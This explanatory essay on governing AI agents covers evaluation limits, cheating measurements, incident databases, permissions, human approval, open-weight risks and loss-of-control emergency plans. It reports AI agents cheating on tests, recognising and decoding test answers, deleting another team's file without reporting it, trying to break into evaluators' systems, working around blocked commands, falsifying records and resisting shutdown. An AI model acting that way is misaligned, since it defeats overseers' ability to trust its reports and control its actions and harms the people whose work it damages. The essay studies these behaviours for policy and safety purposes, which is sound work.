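Even fairly simple software can pass its tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

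Agents are also harder to test because they can often tell when they are being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found its Claude Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out which published test it was taking, find the answers online and decode them. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse if it mistakes a real network for a simulation, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not rule out for its own incident in July.

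Results also depend on how much effort the testers make. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success, so reporting only the 10% figure makes the model look safer than it is. More time, better tools or a larger computing budget can also raise the success rate without any change to the model.

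Test results also go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed in June, failed every test on AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, completed all 12. An annual inspection could have missed that change.

If a law requires a safety test but lets the developer choose it, the developer can pick one on which its model does well, because different tests can rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 safety tests for AI agents and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

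### Cheating during evaluations

AISI has measured how often models cheat in its cyber tests, in which they must find a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. The models may hack within set limits, but AISI counts it as cheating if they leave the task's scope or break the rules to take a shortcut to the goal. A second AI model reads the full record of each run and marks any cheating. Because it can miss cases, AISI treats the counts as minimums.

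When the UK tested five frontier models for cheating, all of them cheated in some runs without being prompted to (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which suggests that training methods matter a great deal.

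Questioning the models afterwards was of little use because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Often, though, the models' written reasoning did not mention cheating, which weakens any plan that relies on reading an agent's reasoning. A log of the agent's actions remains useful.

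AISI staff review the records by hand before publishing a capability result, because a model that found the answer by cheating would otherwise seem more skilled than it is. This takes time, and a government with 30 days to examine a model may not have much. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

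On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

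A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The table combines scores from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with scores Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
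| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank near the top is uncertain. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, and shows that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

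Even at the best score, a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company should expect cheating in about 80 of every 10,000 similar runs. The rate in everyday work may be lower, since the scenarios presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than most tasks do.

A low score here is a poor guide to other dangers. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that outsiders hide in the material an agent reads. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that scored 0.8%, made unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it simulated every action. This finding is compatible with the 0.8% score, because the versions, tasks and safeguards all differed. But a buyer who saw only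 that score would not know that an earlier version had made these simulated attacks two months before.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on more tests. Its public tests are still more independent than a developer's own report.

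Cheating on small tasks may also lead to worse behaviour. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which Anthropic published in August, researchers trained a large model on tasks with loopholes. The model learned to cheat on them, and Faisal reports that this led to more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic normally works to find and close such loopholes, so the experiment shows what might happen if a developer did not.

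### Tracing one agent, several agents and an altered model

How much investigators can learn after an accident depends on who ran the agent and who kept records. The agent in the first row below pays one company's suppliers, and it becomes harder to trace with each later row.

| Situation | What investigators can usually establish | What they may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs one agent, with its own identity and a protected log | Which agent acted, who gave it the task, what it read and what it did | Why it chose that action |
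| The agent deals with agents from four other companies | What each company's agent sent and received, if all five kept records and share them | Which agent introduced the error, and who had authorised that step |
| Someone runs an altered open-weight model on a private computer | What happened on the victim's machines, and perhaps where the connection came from | Which model it was, what its owner told it to do, and whether the owner wanted an attack |

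In the first case, the log may be adequate but nobody may read it in time, as happened at OpenAI in July.

Gaps in the record are more likely when several companies are involved. If each of five companies has usable records nine times out of ten, and the gaps are independent, investigators will have the complete chain 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the time. The records must also share a reference number for the transaction, or nobody can match a payment at one company to an order at another. Competitors may be reluctant to hand over logs that contain prices and customers' names. A law or contract that settles both issues in advance would probably do more for traceability than better logging software.

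Investigators lose most of the evidence when an autonomous system runs on an altered open-weight model. The developer has no log because the model sends it no data, and the owner can delete any local record. Victims' records then matter most. Investigators can sometimes trace the system through the companies that supplied an internet connection, rented out a server or processed a payment, but each company may be in a different country and may keep its records for only a few weeks.

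Agent identifiers would help little in that last case. An attacker has no reason to register with China's identity platform, or to sign requests the way OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does. A missing signature wouldn't show a website that a visitor is an agent, because nearly all human visitors send unsigned requests too. Identifiers are more useful when a service requires them. A bank could refuse payments from any agent without one, and would then know whom to contact about the agents it accepted.

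### What incident databases can and cannot count

Researchers have begun to collect incidents scattered across company reports and online forums. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. In 25 cases, both were present to some degree. A reporting form that covered only damage would miss the deception, which is often more worrying.

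A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI system sorted them into categories, and nobody has verified the events. The most common category is overeagerness, at 43%. About 17% of the incidents involve destructive actions, such as deleting something, and nearly 7% involve unauthorised access. Four fifths caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover. In 121 incidents, or 3.4%, the harm was rated severe, meaning critical or irreversible.

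Neither collection can show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The larger one draws heavily on GitHub, a site for programmers, so it probably overrepresents accidents with code relative to those with invoices or medical appointments. A rise in reports might mean that agents are getting worse, that more people use them or that more users know where to report problems.

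A government could solve part of this problem by requiring large developers to report the number of agent runs along with the number of incidents. Even without the number of runs, the databases are useful for learning how agents fail. A company about to let an agent delete files can read what went wrong elsewhere, and the many harmless incidents are the near misses that several of the national plans want to collect.

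### Limits that an agent cannot talk its way around

Permissions, which don't depend on the model's compliance, have some of the best evidence behind them because accidents have already tested them. During AISI's study of cheating, staff accidentally made one task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. It failed, but AISI believes it might have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

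Partial barriers are less effective. According to MIRI, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get the same result. A list of forbidden commands works only if whoever wrote it thought of every alternative. Blocking everything except the few actions the task requires is usually safer.

Written instructions are weaker still. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, and when that fills up, the software summarises the older parts. Li and colleagues describe incidents in which the summary dropped an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then did something destructive. No attacker was involved, and the agent may have followed every instruction it still had. A payment system that requires a manager's approval avoids this problem because it does not rely on the agent's memory.

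Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, offer a way to set such limits without first settling what a model is able or inclined to do. They ask where an organisation will use the system, what resources it has (such as an internet connection) and what it has permission to do with them (such as publish something online). In AISI's July incident, the agents needed the internet only to download tools. A connection that let them fetch files only from a few approved sites would have prevented most of what followed. The paper proposes a framework rather than reporting a trial, so it cannot show how many accidents a company would avoid by using it.

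### Human approval and false alarms

People sometimes stop an agent that technical controls have missed. In July, for example, the project maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code. The maintainer knew the project, had time to look at the code and lost nothing by refusing it. Someone approving an agent's actions at work may have none of these advantages.

The greatest difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose agents at a large company take 100,000 actions a week, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers will receive 19 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so they should refuse fewer than one in 50 of the flagged actions. After a few weeks, even conscientious reviewers will expect every alarm to be false. Hospital staff who used Epic's sepsis tool faced a similar problem.

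If the company cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and 19 real ones. Roughly one alarm in six is then genuine, which is often enough for a person to take them seriously. Human approval can therefore be more effective when it is requested less often, as long as the remaining requests cover the actions that matter. Rules that only require "human oversight" do not distinguish between the higher and lower false alarm rates.

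Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. For example, an agent that needs a manager's approval to make payments could get more of them approved by making its requests sound urgent and routine. Whoever approves a request should therefore check the facts against an independent source, such as the original invoice, and not just read the agent's summary.

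### Staged access and the open-weight problem

Staged access gives trusted partners time to repair their systems before a model's wider release. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly defenders use it. AISI's shortest estimate of the lag between the best closed models and a recent open-weight one is four months. In that time, an organisation that takes 50 days to repair a weakness can complete only two successive rounds of repairs, while one that takes eight days, as the British government now does on average, can complete 15. Faster repairs may therefore do as much good as a longer delay.

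After release, the developer relies on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Gray Swan held a public competition in November in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 230 attempts on the most resistant model and six on the least resistant. A low success rate gives the developer of a closed model time to notice the failed attempts and suspend the account.

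The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop misuse by suspending a user's account. The model's safeguards are also easier to defeat, because someone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that users can remove some safeguards cheaply. It adds that closed models are vulnerable too, since people have tricked them into ignoring their safeguards and a thief could steal their parameters.

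Some open-weight models are also less reliable before anyone alters them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. Two closed models did worse, so openness does not fully explain the difference.

Publication also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, and a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to a foreign company. A government that wanted to limit the danger would have to test, before publication, whether someone could cheaply turn the model into a capable attacker, because once people have downloaded it, the only protection left is the defences of its possible targets.

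### Emergency plans for loss of control

If these measures fail, a government needs to know who will do what. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out the stages of a response, which he adapts from ordinary cybersecurity practice. For an agent that has copied itself onto rented computers in several countries, they might look like this:

1. **Detection.** A hosting company notices that a customer with no verifiable identity is running a large AI model.
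2. **Verification.** Specialists establish that nobody controls the agent, and that they are not dealing with a criminal or an employee's forgotten experiment.
3. **Containment.** Officials and hosting companies cut the copies off from computing power and networks.
4. **Neutralisation.** They find and remove the remaining copies before they reconnect anything, because a dormant copy could start the whole process again.
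5. **Recovery.** Organisations restore their data and services, change stolen passwords and correct the weakness that let the agent out.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control might occur when agents interact too fast for anyone to supervise, as trading programs can. He recommends automatic circuit breakers designed to be easy to reset for such cases. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. The response then has to escalate in planned steps, because the system may adapt to each one.

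| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected systems and AI tools that work against the agent |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and national limits on networks or computing | Shutting down parts of the network and denying the system computing power, with other countries' help |
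| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, despite catastrophic damage |

The first row is practical now, and Gruetzemacher argues that governments could introduce circuit breakers without losing much political support. The last row would itself be a disaster, because a long power cut would stop hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries. A leader would need to be almost certain it was necessary before ordering one. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one in time.

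Gruetzemacher summarises several earlier proposals published by RAND, a US research organisation. Somani and colleagues emphasised readiness within organisations and coordination between them, and another team outlined the institutions a government would need before it could respond. A third RAND study examined technical ways to stop an escaped system worldwide, including an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. These options mainly show how little would be left to try if the early stages failed.

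Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification, a serious gap because these were the stages that went worst in 2026. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the main attack to notice it, and AISI took three. Choosing between his two kinds of response also requires knowing which kind of incident is under way. The agents in July were pursuing a test score, which suggests an accident, but some of them falsified records, as an adversary would. Officials facing such an incident would probably have to start with measures that suit both kinds, such as isolating the affected machines.

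The other weak point is the authority to order a shutdown. A company can shut down its own agents, and a hosting company can disconnect a customer, but someone must be able to order them to do so at any hour, even if the owner objects or cannot be found. Britain may give ministers part of this power over essential services, while China's published principles call for an emergency response without specifying who would order a shutdown. A government could find many of the gaps by running an exercise with a developer, a cloud company and a telephone operator, which would cost far less than a new testing centre.

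### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Sceptics can reasonably question whether such an emergency is likely enough to justify the preparations. They have some support from the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues, which judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. Three researchers independently scored each experiment on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. None of the 19 studies received the top score on the last question.

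The review also tested how far its conclusions depended on the strictness of the scoring.

| Property | Studies | Strict scoring | The review's own scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Acting independently on complex goals | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
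| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing its own situation | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

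The results on deception are the most stable. One study provides evidence of self-copying and one provides evidence against it. The property in the last row includes a model's knowledge of its own workings as well as its ability to recognise tests, so the row does not necessarily contradict the reports that models recognise tests. A model may also recognise a famous test because it remembers the questions from training, which is different from awareness. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because the test result is unreliable either way.

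The danger could still be large even though the evidence is weak. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to realistically test the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible laboratory would let an agent try to escape onto the real internet. If governments waited for evidence as good as they expect for ordinary crime, they might get it only from a disaster. However, the review favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

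Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. It makes sense to begin with measures that are useful even if loss of control never happens. Narrow permissions, protected logs and faster repairs qualify, unlike a power to shut down a national network, because they also help against criminals and ordinary mistakes.

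### The argument for resilience

Some sceptics go further and want governments to put most of their effort into society's ability to withstand harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

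The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* applies similar reasoning to the law. It responds to an author who thinks cyber and biological dangers justify restricting what companies can release. It sets out the disadvantages of such powers and discusses ways to improve resilience without them. Resilience measures such as repairing a hospital's software take away nobody's freedom, while a government with the power to block models can make mistakes or favour its friends, as critics of the American system fear.

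Resilience also has an advantage over controls on developers, which work only if the developer cooperates or a government can compel it to. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many existing approaches rely on such controls, identifying dangerous abilities in models and then changing how companies develop or distribute those models. A well-defended power company, by contrast, is harder to attack whether the agent comes from a criminal, a foreign state or a careless laboratory, and whether or not anyone can trace it.

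The argument from slow adoption is less convincing for autonomous attacks. Hospitals may take years to trust an agent with patients, and that caution protects them from their own agents but doesn't slow an agent that someone else runs. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into it, and neither had the Australian officials who ran the Medicare portal.

Resilience also takes money and time that many organisations do not have. A large bank can hire people to repair weaknesses within days, while a village clinic may depend on one part-time contractor. The benefits are hard to see because failed attacks do not make the news. This may be one reason governments have been slow to pay for resilience. Some harm is also impossible to recover from, so relying on resilience alone means assuming that no such harm will occur.

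Gruetzemacher takes the possibility of catastrophe much more seriously than these sceptics do, but he also recommends investing in resilience, because he thinks it is politically easier than a pause and can begin at once. The two sides disagree about what else governments should do, but their agreement on resilience gives ministers good reason to fund repairs, backups and emergency exercises before settling the argument about superintelligence.
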